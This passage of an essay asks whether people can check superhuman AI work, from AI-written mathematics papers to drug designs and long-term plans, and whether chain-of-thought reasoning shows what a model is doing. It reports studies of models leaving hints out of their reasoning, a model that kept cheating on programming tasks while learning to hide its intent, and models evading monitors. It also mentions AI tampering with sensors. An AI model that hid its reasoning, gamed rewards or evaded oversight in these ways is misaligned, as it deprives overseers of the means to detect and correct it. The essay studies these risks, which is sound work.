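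The collection claims major advances. One is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where earlier methods couldn't rule them out. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would win an instant Fields Medal. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematical community hasn't confirmed the famous results and the independent panel OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed them.

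Some of the papers are hard to follow even for specialists. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". OpenAI has already withdrawn or amended several papers.

His reaction doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from missing definitions and motivation, from errors, or from an idea that is truly hard. Better writing would help with the first, while experts might need years to understand the third. People edited the zeta paper to make it more readable, which suggests that some of the trouble lies in presentation. For now, a formalised paper that no expert can explain is a case of (b), in which people know that every step is valid but can't say what the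 steps are doing. A few days of reading can't show that it is a case of (c).

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences where people can work on understanding the major results. An earlier case gives some hope that people can learn things from AI-generated proofs that they can use elsewhere. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and the company says the disproof has already inspired further work.

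The release also complicates Christiano's claim that checking is much easier than finding. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, while experts often need months or years to review a major proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already reported that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A person may still find it easier to check a proof than to discover it, which is what Christiano meant. But a human checker who works more slowly than the machine will fall further behind with every release unless another machine does the checking. Lean can do this for formal proofs, but few other fields have a comparable tool.

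### Why a plan is harder to check than a theorem

A verified theorem is safe to accept even if an opaque system with bad goals found the proof. Whatever its goals, the system could succeed only by proving the statement, and the statement is all the mathematician asked for. People can therefore use opaque reasoning safely when they can state exactly what they want and confirm that they got it, which is an exception to the dilemma's suggestion that they must either understand a computation or trust it blindly.

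Suppose an AI system designs a drug and supplies a formal proof that the molecule will attach to a certain protein. Lean could confirm that this follows from a given mathematical model of the chemistry, but not that the model describes a human body accurately or that attaching to the protein is all the patient needs. Doctors could add conditions that the drug must not damage the liver or heart, or interact dangerously with patients' other medicines. But they could only list harms they thought of, and the drug might still cause others. Similarly, Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program passes its test while also sending out phone signals, because the test doesn't check for them.

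A long-term plan for a company or a country is even harder to check. Its effects depend on how people react, and much of what would make the outcome good or bad has no agreed definition. Every step may be valid under the stated assumptions while the goal leaves out something essential. To notice the omission, somebody has to understand what the plan is likely to do and compare it with what people care about. Formal checking removes mistakes in deduction, but it doesn't reveal this kind of omission.

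Christiano's claim is most convincing between these extremes. Engineers can measure an engine's thrust without knowing how its designer came up with it, and they have learned from decades of failures what else to test. The claim is weaker for harms that are new, slow to appear or deliberately hidden. Christiano grants in a footnote that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on in ways they couldn't recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time.

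### Whether written reasoning shows what a model is doing

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. If these passages were complete and accurate, people could follow a model's reasoning without being able to read its weights, and much superhuman work would fall under (a). The October mathematics release gives abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results. Even a full record helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

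In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer without learning that the hint had changed it.

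However, using a hint takes very little thought, so a model doesn't need to write about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to contain real information. In the paper's experiments, models had trouble hiding what they were doing on such tasks unless they received considerable help. This is encouraging because the most dangerous plans would probably take a lot of reasoning, though a more capable model can do more of that reasoning without writing anything down.

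Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote that it intended to cheat. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it eventually learned to leave the intention out while continuing to cheat. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of result in his 2022 list, arguing that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers can keep bad reasoning visible by not penalising it, but then they have to leave it in place.

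A chain of thought may become hard to read even when nobody punishes its content. DeepSeek (2025) trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became more readable and performance fell slightly. This is a direct example of the dilemma, in which keeping the reasoning readable to people means giving up some capability.

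In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect important facts about a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to cheat, from what they can observe, including the model's written reasoning. A decrease in a leading model is bad news for any plan in which people supervise capable assistants by reading what they write. It doesn't mean that the model thinks in concepts people couldn't learn, because a model can use familiar ideas without writing them down. But an overseer who never sees those ideas is no more able to object to them than one who couldn't understand them.
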